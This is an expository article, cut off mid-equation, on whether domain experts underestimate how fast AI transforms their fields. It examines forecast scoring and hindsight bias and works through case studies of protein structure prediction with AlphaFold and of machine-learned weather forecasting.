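# Why domain experts underestimate how fast foundation models transform their fields

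## What it means for an expert to underestimate AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) has changed how scientists in several fields work in little more than a decade. AI systems now predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather and prove new theorems, and some specialists in each of these fields have since said they expected such results to take much longer. Cases like these have led to the thesis that people who know a field well tend to underestimate how fast AI will transform it. If the thesis is true, it matters for policy, because governments ask specialists what AI will soon be able to do and what harm could follow. Whether it is true depends a good deal on who counts as an expert and what counts as a wrong forecast.

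### Foundation models and specialised systems

The thesis mainly concerns foundation models, a term that *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The best-known examples are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They first learn to predict the next word in a text from the words before it, which requires no human labelling. After enough text, a model has picked up patterns that are useful for much more than predicting words. Developers can then adapt it by training it a little further on one task or by describing the task in words. The second method surprised even AI researchers. It appeared in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable parameters, compared with its predecessor's 1.5 billion, and according to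 Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had trained the model for it or anticipated it.

Before about 2010, domain experts had to write rules that turned raw pixels into features a program could use to recognise objects in photographs. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on the raw data, removed most of that work, and foundation models went further because one model could be reused for many tasks. Advances could now come from outside a field, with little help from its specialists.

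Some of the most famous cases do not involve foundation models in the strict sense. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, and the first AI weather models were deep-learning systems built for one job. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might oversee the most capable models, gives weather data as an example of data too narrow to count as broad, but it also concedes that breadth is hard to define. The boundary is blurred. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to other tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind to a protein. The specialised systems therefore test a wider claim, that general learning methods with enough data and computing power advance faster than a field's specialists expect, and evidence for that claim does not necessarily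 apply to language models.

### Who forecasts, and what they forecast

A field specialist is an expert in a field that AI is changing, such as virology or meteorology. An AI researcher builds or studies AI systems. The two are easy to confuse because some forecasting studies use "domain expert" for an AI researcher who answers questions about AI. If such a study finds that domain experts underestimated a test score, that isn't evidence that field specialists underestimate AI.

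Building AI systems doesn't make a person good at predicting them either. For her large surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022, Katja Grace invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Scott Alexander observed in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that many of them had worked on a vision program or a robot arm and might never have thought hard about when machines would match humans at everything.

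*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy with superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven forecasting record. Most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament on mainly geopolitical questions, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The panel's questions include capability forecasts, about what a system will be able to do, and impact forecasts, about what will change in practice. In its capability forecast, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. In its impact forecast, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by the same year.

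An expert can underestimate what AI is able to do without underestimating its impact on their field. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview by the institute behind the panel, superforecaster Dan Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Mayland expected self-driving cars to provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert said 7.3%. He attributed the gap to regulation and the slow work of expanding from city to city. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evaluation gap", in which results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, often overstate how useful a system is in real work. A radiologist, for example, could badly underestimate AI's score on a test and still correctly predict its effect on the hospital. The thesis that foundation models transform fields is a claim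 about impact, which a benchmark result alone cannot establish.

### Scoring a forecast

We can score a forecast only after a stated rule settles the outcome, and that rule can affect the score as much as the event does. One question for the expert panel asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Mayland noticed that the institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, and so gave only 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. Under that rule, a correct proof published in 2026 would not count against the 2% forecast for 2027.

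The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

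An expert who gave an event a 10% chance may have made a better forecast than one who said 50%, even if the event happened. The squared error in that case is 0.81 for the first expert and 0.25 for the second. But if events of this sort happen one time in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% will have an error of 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times in every ten forecasts, on average, for a mean of 0.09. A forecaster who always says 50% will have a mean error of 0.25.

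Forecasters like the Brier score because an honest forecast gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero when the forecaster states the true chance. The second depends only on the question, and is 0.25 for a coin toss but 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. An expert who answers mostly questions about unlikely events will therefore score well without knowing much. Because of this dependence on the question, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn against comparing Brier scores between sets of questions with different base rates.

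Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can be perfect even when the forecasts are uninformative. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but has said nothing useful. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the future pope, and 0.5% to everyone else looks worse calibrated but knows more. The second forecaster gets a slightly better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

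Surveys often ask for a year instead of a probability, so the error is measured in years. Grace asked AI researchers when each milestone would have an even chance of having been reached. In 2016 their median answer for writing simple Python programs, such as a standard sorting routine, was 2026, but Alexander dates the achievement to 2021, which makes the forecast five years too late. Their answer for beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds was 2020, which was at least three years too early, because AI still had not done it by mid-2023. An unbiased panel should err about equally often in each direction, and by Alexander's count the 2016 panel did, with six milestones forecast too late and six too early.

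The 2022 panel looks far worse. Nine of 32 milestones came sooner than its median dates and none came later. But the earliest of those dates was 2024 and Alexander was grading in 2023, so no forecast could yet have proved too fast. The size of the errors is more telling. Eight of the nine milestones came so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving by then, and a calibrated panel would expect about three such cases at most. Some had already been reached when the panel made its forecasts. An AI system beat leading poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the panel put that milestone in 2027.

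### Why one surprise proves little

An expert who gives a 10% chance to an event that then happens may not have made a mistake, since events with that probability should happen one time in ten. But if ten independent events were each given a 10% chance and all of them happened, the only sensible conclusion would be that the forecasts were too low. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that result would be one in ten billion.

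But questions about AI are not independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress is fast in general and all ten events happen, and a 90% chance that none of them happens. Then 10% is the correct forecast for every question, and the chance of all ten surprises together is also 10%. Paleka and colleagues give the example of September 2024, when the answers to many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election.

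In AI, the general pace of progress plays the role of the election, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. Between tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, it was still 0.68. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores across 156 language models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half. Epoch cautions that including models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models rank in the same order on almost any test. This hardly matters for judging forecasts, because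 the experts were trying to predict improvement over the years.

Why scores move together is less clear. One underlying ability may help with everything, or developers may be paying for separate improvements in every area at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the second explanation in Anthropic's Claude models, which at the time were strong at carrying out tasks on a computer but less so at advanced mathematics. Under either explanation, a forecaster who misjudges the shared cause, whether ability or investment, will be wrong on many questions at once.

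The loss of information can be large. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation *r*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent errors. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the errors on ten questions carry less information than two independent errors. Grace's 2022 survey shows this effect. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five of the nine early milestones by itself.

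Misses by different people at different times are stronger evidence that experts underestimate AI. Paleka and colleagues make a similar point about forecasting systems, recommending tests over several separate periods, each with a new forecasting date, so that no single event decides the whole result. It also helps to look at the same people's forecasts on other subjects, in case they are cautious about all technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology.

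### Records, memories and the choice of cases

After a breakthrough, specialists often say that it astonished them. Such statements are weaker evidence of what they had expected than they appear, because people can misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked participants to estimate the likelihood of various outcomes before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and to recall those estimates afterwards. As Bernstein (2016) recounts in *Looking Backward and Forward*, some who had thought a meeting between Nixon and Mao unlikely later remembered having thought it likely. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It also appeared in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, where 399 participants' memories of how confident they had been before a task shifted towards how well they actually did.

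Hindsight can lead specialists to understate how surprised they were, but it can also lead them to overstate it. If it only made them understate it, a remembered surprise would be strong evidence of a real one. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) separates memory for one's earlier judgement from the feeling that one could have foreseen the result. It cites an experiment in which people who had lost money on a risky share, in a fictitious purchase, rated the loss as less foreseeable afterwards than before. Seeing a loss as unforeseeable may spare a person some blame, although the evidence that it serves this purpose is mixed. A specialist whose work a computer program has overtaken may have a similar motive. Without a record made at the time, nobody can tell in which direction the specialist's memory is wrong.

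The best evidence that an expert underestimated AI is a forecast written down before the event, with a date, a probability and a rule for resolution. A published remark that a problem will take "decades" is weaker evidence, and a recollection is weaker still. Even a proper record needs careful reading, because wording alone can change the answer. Grace's 2016 survey asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When the survey asked the same about every occupation, after a list of particular jobs, the median was 2138.

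The choice of cases can mislead as badly as memory. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) describes an imaginary group whose model predicted the last three large floods to within a day. The group had left out the false alarms, and the model had predicted "10 of the last 3" floods. A collection of experts whom AI surprised has the reverse problem because it leaves out the cautious forecasts that proved right. News coverage makes this worse because reporters seldom write about breakthroughs that didn't happen. If well-calibrated experts give each of 1,000 events a 10% chance, about 100 of the events will happen. A reader who saw only those 100 could conclude that the experts had blundered, and would need to see the other 900 to learn that they had judged the odds correctly.

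## Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape strongly affects what the protein can do, such as which molecules it can bind. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Since the 1970s they have tried to compute it from the sequence instead. Their work is a good first test of the thesis because they publicly scored their own progress long before AI companies took an interest.

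### The contest and its scores

The scores come from CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' account of the 2020 round, describes the procedure. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just found, or are about to find, but have not made public, so entrants cannot tune their methods to fit the answers. Entrants receive the sequences and usually have three weeks to return their predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

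The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and finds the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within a given distance of its proper place. By the definition in *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, the score is the average of four such percentages, for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre):

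GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

A prediction would score 70 if 40% of its amino acids were within 1 ångström of their experimentally determined positions, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who builds machine-learning models of proteins and entered the 2018 contest, gives a rough guide to the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020).

| GDT_TS | Rough meaning |
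|---|---|
| 20 | A random prediction |
| 50 | The overall fold is right |
| 70 | The path of the whole chain is accurate |
| Above 90 | The small details are right as well |

Even a perfect method would rarely score 100, because experimental structures contain errors too.

For years, scores barely rose on hard targets, which are proteins that resemble no known structure. AlQuraishi's earlier essay, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), describes about ten flat years before 2012. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) listed automatic programs catching up with human modelling teams among the highlights of the 2006 round. According to *Blind testing cross-linking/mass spectrometry under the auspices of the 11th critical assessment*, 19 groups averaged 40.9 on one set of difficult proteins in 2014, even when assessors counted only the best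 of each group's five attempts.

Progress resumed when researchers learned to infer structure from evolutionary data. Related species carry slightly different versions of the same protein, which fold into nearly the same shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. Biologists proposed using this signal in 1994, but it is hard to interpret, because if A touches B and B touches C, A and C may also change together without touching. Between 2000 and 2014, only about 20% of the most confident predictions of contacts between distant parts of a chain were right, even though far more sequences had become available. As Kryshtafovych and colleagues recount, better statistical methods raised that to just under 50%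 in 2016, and deep learning raised it to about 70% in 2018.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered the CASP contest in 2018 with a system called AlphaFold and clearly won the hard category. In *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, the blogger automatic-ally (2018) read AlQuraishi's chart as showing that the leading score on hard targets rose from 40 to about 58 in two years. AlQuraishi himself estimated the gain at about 1.8 times what one would have expected from the previous few contests.

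AlphaFold 2 followed in 2020 with a median score of 92.4 over all targets. For the most difficult proteins, the organisers' trend line for the best models rose from just above 60 in 2018 to about 85 in 2020. About two-thirds of all targets had a prediction as accurate as an experiment could be expected to verify. Other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table, with one protein per row and corresponding positions in the same column. It also searches for known structures of similar proteins, which it can use as templates, though it often works without them.

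A neural network then works on two tables. One contains the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein, which comes to represent how the two are placed relative to each other. The network updates both tables with attention, a method in which each entry draws information from the other entries, and the network calculates how much weight to give each from the data. Patterns of shared mutation in the sequence table change the pair table, and the emerging geometry in the pair table changes how the network processes the sequences. If position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network updates each pair using the pairs that complete a triangle with it.

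After 48 rounds of this, the structure module turns the result into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and rotate, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and shifts them step by step into place. The system then feeds its answer back through the whole network several times to improve it. It also estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

In *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, Senior, Evans and colleagues describe the 2018 version of AlphaFold, whose networks predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids. A separate procedure then looked for a shape that fit those distances. In AlphaFold 2, the network itself produces the shape, so DeepMind could train every stage together to reduce the error in the final structure.

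DeepMind built much of AlphaFold on the work of specialists in the field. Biologists had worked out how to use compensating mutations, and they had spent decades building the public archive of structures that DeepMind used for training. Jinbo Xu, another specialist, published a method for predicting distances a few weeks before the 2018 results, apparently without knowing of DeepMind's similar idea. AlQuraishi had built one of the first systems trained end to end to predict shape from sequence, though it scored poorly. David Jones, who had worked on protein contacts for years, co-authored the paper on the first AlphaFold. Attention, which had already transformed language models, came from machine learning, as did much of the engineering skill. Kryshtafovych and colleagues judged that DeepMind's 2018 methods were built directly on the CASP community's ideas, while its 2020 system added important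 insights of its own.

### What the specialists had written down

No structural biologist seems to have published a dated, numerical forecast of CASP scores before the 2018 contest. The nearest thing is an assumption the organisers made in 2008, when they added a category for refining rough models. They believed that learning from data would only go so far and that atomic accuracy would require simulating the physics. They now consider that assumption wrong. None of the refined models in 2020 came near the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 reached directly. This was a real and shared error, but it was about the method and included no date.

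The best forecast in writing is in AlQuraishi's 2018 essay. He wrote that if the improved trend continued, the problem of getting the overall shape right could count as solved "perhaps in two CASPs, i.e. four years", with a mean score of about 85. He also said there was no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and suspected that people had left the CASP meeting a little too optimistic. The trend line for the hardest targets reached about 85 in two years.

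The forecast was about two years too slow over a four-year horizon, even though AlQuraishi had adjusted the field's own rate of progress for AlphaFold's arrival. It was also conditional and included no probability, so it cannot be given a Brier score. A cruder method would have missed too. Adding another 18-point gain to automatic-ally's figure of 58 gives 76 for 2020, about nine points too low, although the two series do not measure quite the same thing.

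AlQuraishi remembers a much larger error than his 2018 essay shows. After the 2020 results, people on Twitter quoted the essay as proof that he had seen them coming, and he replied that he "most certainly had not". He recalled expecting scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s, but admitted that he had never written this down. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of about 80. His account is quite possibly accurate, but he gave it from memory in the week after the results. The essay supports an error of two years, so the evidence for an error of seven years or more is his recollection.

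In the same essay, AlQuraishi made a bolder claim about predicting a protein's shape from its sequence alone, without comparing it to related proteins. He saw no real progress on this problem and thought a solution could be 20 years away. Progress came much sooner. Two years later, accuracy on the hardest CASP targets no longer fell when a protein had few known relatives, and DeepMind's own larger tests included some accurate predictions for proteins with none. The problem was not fully solved, since AlphaFold 2 still generally relied on relatives and did somewhat worse when there were fewer than about 30.

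Other specialists left less evidence of what they expected. *Homology modeling in the time of collective and artificial intelligence*, a long review published in mid-November 2020, about two weeks before the CASP results, still described predicting structure from sequence alone as an open question. That was the usual view at the time, but calling a problem open is not a forecast of how long it will stay open.

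This case therefore supports the thesis only moderately. There is plenty of evidence that experts were astonished, and the organisers used the word "astonishingly" in their report. But the evidence of a recorded forecast that proved wrong comes mainly from one person, who worked on machine learning as well as proteins and was more careful than most.

### Complexes, language models and a plateau

Specialists made better forecasts after the shock. In December 2020, AlQuraishi predicted that moving from single proteins to complexes of several proteins would be easier than solving single proteins had been. The CASP organisers also named complexes as the next problem likely to be solved. In 2022, methods based on AlphaFold greatly improved the accuracy of predictions for complexes.

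Then progress slowed. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the best models of complexes in the 2024 contest scored about 0.8 out of 1 for reproducing the contacts between proteins. That was only slightly higher than in 2022, and the targets may have been easier. Scores for single proteins also stopped rising, in their case because most predictions were already about as close to the experimental structures as the experiments' own errors allowed. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that entrants had correctly predicted the fold of every target. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, but it was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 on proteins. A forecaster who had assumed that progress would continue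 at the pace of 2020 would by then have been too optimistic about complexes.

Another line of work uses protein language models, which are foundation models in the strict sense. Developers train them on billions of protein sequences, much as others train chatbots on text, and then adapt them to predict structures or design new proteins. In May 2026 Biohub, a biomedical institute in California, released ESMFold2 together with an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, over 800 million more than the AlphaFold database contains. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that ESMFold2 outperforms AlphaFold 3 on complexes, including antibodies bound to their targets. Many of the antibodies and other binding proteins that Biohub's team designed with it worked in the laboratory. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist in Seoul, wanted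 to know how well it does on proteins very unlike any known structure, because his group had found that the first ESMFold was weak on them.

The CASP organisers rebuilt the 2026 contest around what remains hard. They describe a performance plateau and say they will concentrate on immune complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA and proteins that change shape (CASP, 2026). Their call for targets gave the rule of thumb that a protein AlphaFold 3 models well is probably too easy to include. A Chinese team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including immune complexes, with a system that runs several prediction programs and selects among their answers. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports ranks without scores, so it does not show whether the plateau has ended.

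### Was the protein problem solved?

John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, and his fellow organisers agreed, at least for single proteins with a stable shape. Some biologists objected that a real solution would also explain how a protein folds, and that flexible proteins and drug discovery remained unsolved problems. If they are right, the specialists' caution might have been more justified than it seemed in 2020.

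The objection predates the forecast's failure. In 2018, AlQuraishi had already listed the folding process and the precision needed for drug design as separate problems, and he thought both were far from solved. But his four-year forecast was about the final shape, which CASP had always tested, so the difficulty of the other problems doesn't make the forecast correct.

A protein's final shape can be predicted without understanding how the protein folds. The case for including the folding process goes back to Cyrus Levinthal's 1968 argument that a chain has too many possible shapes to find the right one by trying them all. It therefore seemed to need a specific path, and predicting the shape seemed to require knowing that path. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call this a fallacy. A protein's energy falls as it folds, which guides it towards the right shape from many starting points, and biologists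 have designed many new proteins that fold properly, without designing a path for any of them. How proteins fold is still an open scientific problem. In 2020 AlQuraishi did not foresee DeepMind making comparable progress on it within five years, and his caution has held up well, since no such breakthrough came in that time.

The objectors have strong evidence on flexible proteins. Many proteins work by switching between shapes, while AlphaFold 2 was trained largely on single, static ones. The 2024 contest included ten targets with more than one distinct shape. Assessors counted five as partial successes, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues report accurate structures of a previously unknown shape for only one. In a separate test on a flexible link between two parts of a protein, none of 35 entries came close to matching both kinds of experimental data. Nearly all RNA predictions were also poor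 when there was no similar known structure to copy, probably because far fewer RNA structures exist to train on. "There's a whole string of these problems," Moult told Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026).

AlphaFold 2 was useful to structural biologists at once. Its predictions helped solve three difficult crystal structures during the 2020 contest. But AlQuraishi expected little change for drug companies in the short term, because most of the cost of a new drug comes later, in testing its effects on the body, and because chemists need to know how a small molecule sits in a protein, which AlphaFold 2 did not predict.

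AlphaFold 3 does predict this, and in 2024 it beat every entrant on targets that drug companies had supplied. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, about the most a chemist can accept when choosing which compound to make next, so roughly half of its predictions were good enough. These were well-studied proteins, and such methods do much worse on unfamiliar ones. Entrants were also poor at ranking molecules by how tightly they would bind. The agreement between predicted and true rankings reached only 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The rankings did not improve when the organisers gave entrants the experimental structures and let them try again, so more accurate structure prediction would not have been enough to fix them.

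## Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters check their predictions against the real weather every day, so they can quickly see whether a new method is better than the old one. They also left clearer evidence of what they expected from AI than the protein specialists did. Researchers in the field published papers in 2018 and 2021 on whether learned models could replace physical ones, and the first learned models to match the best physical forecasts appeared in 2022.

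### Forecasting from physics

The standard method, numerical weather prediction, calculates the atmosphere's future from its present state using equations for the motion, mass, energy and pressure of air. Nobody can solve these equations exactly, so a computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, calculates how each will change over a short time step, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than a box, so modellers represent their average effect with simplified formulas.

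The computer also needs a starting state. Even millions of measurements a day leave much of the atmosphere unobserved, so weather centres fill the gaps by data assimilation. They take a recent short forecast as a first guess and adjust it to fit the new observations, allowing for likely errors in both. The result is called an analysis. Applying the same procedure to decades of old observations produces a reanalysis, a complete and consistent record of past weather.

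Small errors in a forecast's starting state grow quickly because the atmosphere is chaotic. Since 1992, weather centres have therefore used ensembles, which are sets of model runs from slightly different starting states. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the forecast is. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces 51 forecasts at a time, reaching 15 days ahead, on a grid of boxes about 9 kilometres wide.

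Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, estimated that forecasts gained about one day of range per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Improvements were slow to develop and spread. The best method of data assimilation took more than ten years to develop. ECMWF adopted it in 1997, but the US Naval Research Laboratory did not until 2009. At one day per decade, forecasts would have gained about ten hours of range between 2018 and 2022.

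### What the specialists wrote

Peter Bauer also co-wrote the first of the two papers, *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models* (Dueben and Bauer, 2018). He and Dueben asked whether a neural network could compete with ECMWF's physical model, and built a very simple one to identify the difficulties. It divided the globe into a grid of 1,860 points and predicted one quantity, the height at which air pressure drops to roughly half its value at sea level. They trained it on 67,200 hourly snapshots from a reanalysis. For five days its forecasts were better than assuming that nothing would change, and at first they also beat a physical model with a very coarse grid. But their quality fell quickly after a couple of days, and no version stayed stable for more than two weeks.

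Dueben and Bauer concluded that whether networks would ever match the best physical models "remains an open question". They recommended starting with short-term and regional forecasts. They thought it would "be difficult for these models to compete" in medium-range forecasts, which look about three days to two weeks ahead, and in longer ones. They expected difficulty keeping long forecasts stable, particularly in a changing climate, and capturing the complex interactions between weather features.

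In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021) were a little more open to the idea. They thought it "not inconceivable" that physical models would one day become obsolete, but only after "a number of fundamental breakthroughs". They expected success to depend on building physical constraints into the networks. They also noted that some of their colleagues' scepticism came from experiments with networks far too simple for the task.

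Neither paper gave a date or a probability, so we cannot calculate a Brier score or an error in years. "Difficult" and "open question" are compatible with almost any outcome. The 2022 models also did not meet the standard set by Schultz and colleagues, who asked about replacing the whole process, including data assimilation. The 2018 statement about the medium range is better evidence of underestimation, because the first successes came in the range that Dueben and Bauer had advised leaving for later.

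Some specialists were more hopeful. *WeatherBench* (2020) introduced a shared set of data and tests for learned models and suggested that they might outperform physical models where those struggle. Dale Durran, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Washington, was already working on a replacement for physical models. His *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?* (2021) presented a network that forecast six variables on a grid of about 1.4 degrees. The following spring, Durran, Weyn and colleagues (2022) gave a talk titled *Toward Replacing Current NWP with Deep Learning Weather Prediction*.

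The most pessimistic account of what experts believed was written after the breakthrough. *Inductive biases in deep learning models for weather prediction* (2023) describes progress as "quick and unexpected" and reports a common view that the medium range was too challenging and the physical models too strong. Most meteorologists may well have thought this. But as with AlQuraishi and AlphaFold, people remembered stronger doubts than they had put in writing.

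### How a learned model makes a forecast

Two of the models that changed the field were Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese technology company Huawei, and GraphCast, from Google DeepMind. Their developers trained both on about four decades of reanalysis. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, the Pangu-Weather paper, describes how such a network learns to predict the weather some hours ahead from the weather at one moment. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the prediction error, without using the equations of motion.

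To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as the next input. GraphCast takes the two latest states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one:

*X*(*t* + 6h) = *f*(*X*(*t*), *X*(*t* − 6h))

A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps of six hours each. Each step adds some error, so fewer steps are usually better. Huawei therefore trained separate Pangu-Weather networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A seven-day forecast can take seven 24-hour steps.

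Among other things, Dueben and Bauer were wrong about long time steps. Their network did much worse with steps longer than an hour, and they expected that a finer grid would most likely need even shorter steps, as it does in physical models. GraphCast's grid spacing is a quarter of a degree, 24 times finer than theirs, yet its steps are six times longer. Their best network calculated the change at each point from a small area around it, which is too little information for a long step because weather from outside that area can reach the point during the step. GraphCast can pass information over long distances within a single step.

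GraphCast beat ECMWF's best single forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. It needs less than a minute on a single specialised chip to produce a ten-day forecast. According to the Pangu-Weather paper, a conventional ten-day simulation can take hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of nodes. *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026) reports that by November 2026 ECMWF was testing a package that lets public institutions run AI forecasts on machines similar to desktop computers.

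Schultz and colleagues had warned that a fair comparison must count the whole process, and doing so makes the savings smaller. A learned model that starts from a conventional analysis still needs a weather centre to produce that analysis. The reanalysis used for training also took substantial resources to produce, though centres had already made it for other purposes.

### From experiment to daily use

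Weather centres adopted the new models much faster than they had adopted the best method of data assimilation. ECMWF was soon running Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and two other outside models alongside its own. It put its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with a global model based on GraphCast. Routine use on both sides of the Atlantic came about three years after the first strong results.

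Most of these systems were built for one job, but Microsoft's Aurora is closer to a foundation model in the strict sense. Its developers trained a network with 1.3 billion parameters on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then adapted it to several tasks. It outperformed operational forecasts of air quality, ocean waves, tropical cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather. ECMWF has begun to extend AIFS in a similar way, and its *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026) describes a prototype that forecasts waves, sea ice and the ocean surface together with the atmosphere.

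*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's learned cyclone model set a new standard for operational forecasts in the 2025 hurricane season. The cyclone model's successor, WeatherNext 3, issues a new global forecast every hour, while traditional global models issue one every six hours.

Learned models have also caught up at longer range, where Dueben and Bauer had again expected them to struggle. In December 2026 ECMWF announced an experimental version of AIFS that forecasts up to six weeks ahead in 24-hour steps. Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS* that it matches the physical ensemble's skill from the second week to the sixth. It also gives useful forecasts of one part of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow-moving pattern of tropical storms that affects weather around the world, about eight days further ahead than the physical ensemble. Skill at this range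 depends on events that happen only a few times a year, so the developers kept five whole years out of the training data for testing.

Forecasters still use physical models. In November 2026 NOAA introduced a new one for short-term forecasts over North America, which the director of the National Weather Service called the biggest improvement to its regional models in years, according to CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026). A meteorologist who predicted in 2021 that physics-based forecasting would still be essential in 2026 would have been right.

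### Record heat and blurred forecasts

Extreme weather was one of the sceptics' main worries. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that a decade of data would give a model fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain to learn from at any given place in Germany. For several years the evidence seemed to support them. Case studies found that learned models understated the strongest winds in storms, and a global study by Zhang and colleagues in 2026 found that the models underestimated the number and intensity of record-breaking extremes, especially heat.

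Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that such studies compared two different kinds of forecast. Developers trained the early models to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of all plausible outcomes. If a forecast *a* has to cover an uncertain temperature *Y*, the expected squared error is

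E[(*Y* − *a*)²] = Var(*Y*) + (E[*Y*] − *a*)²

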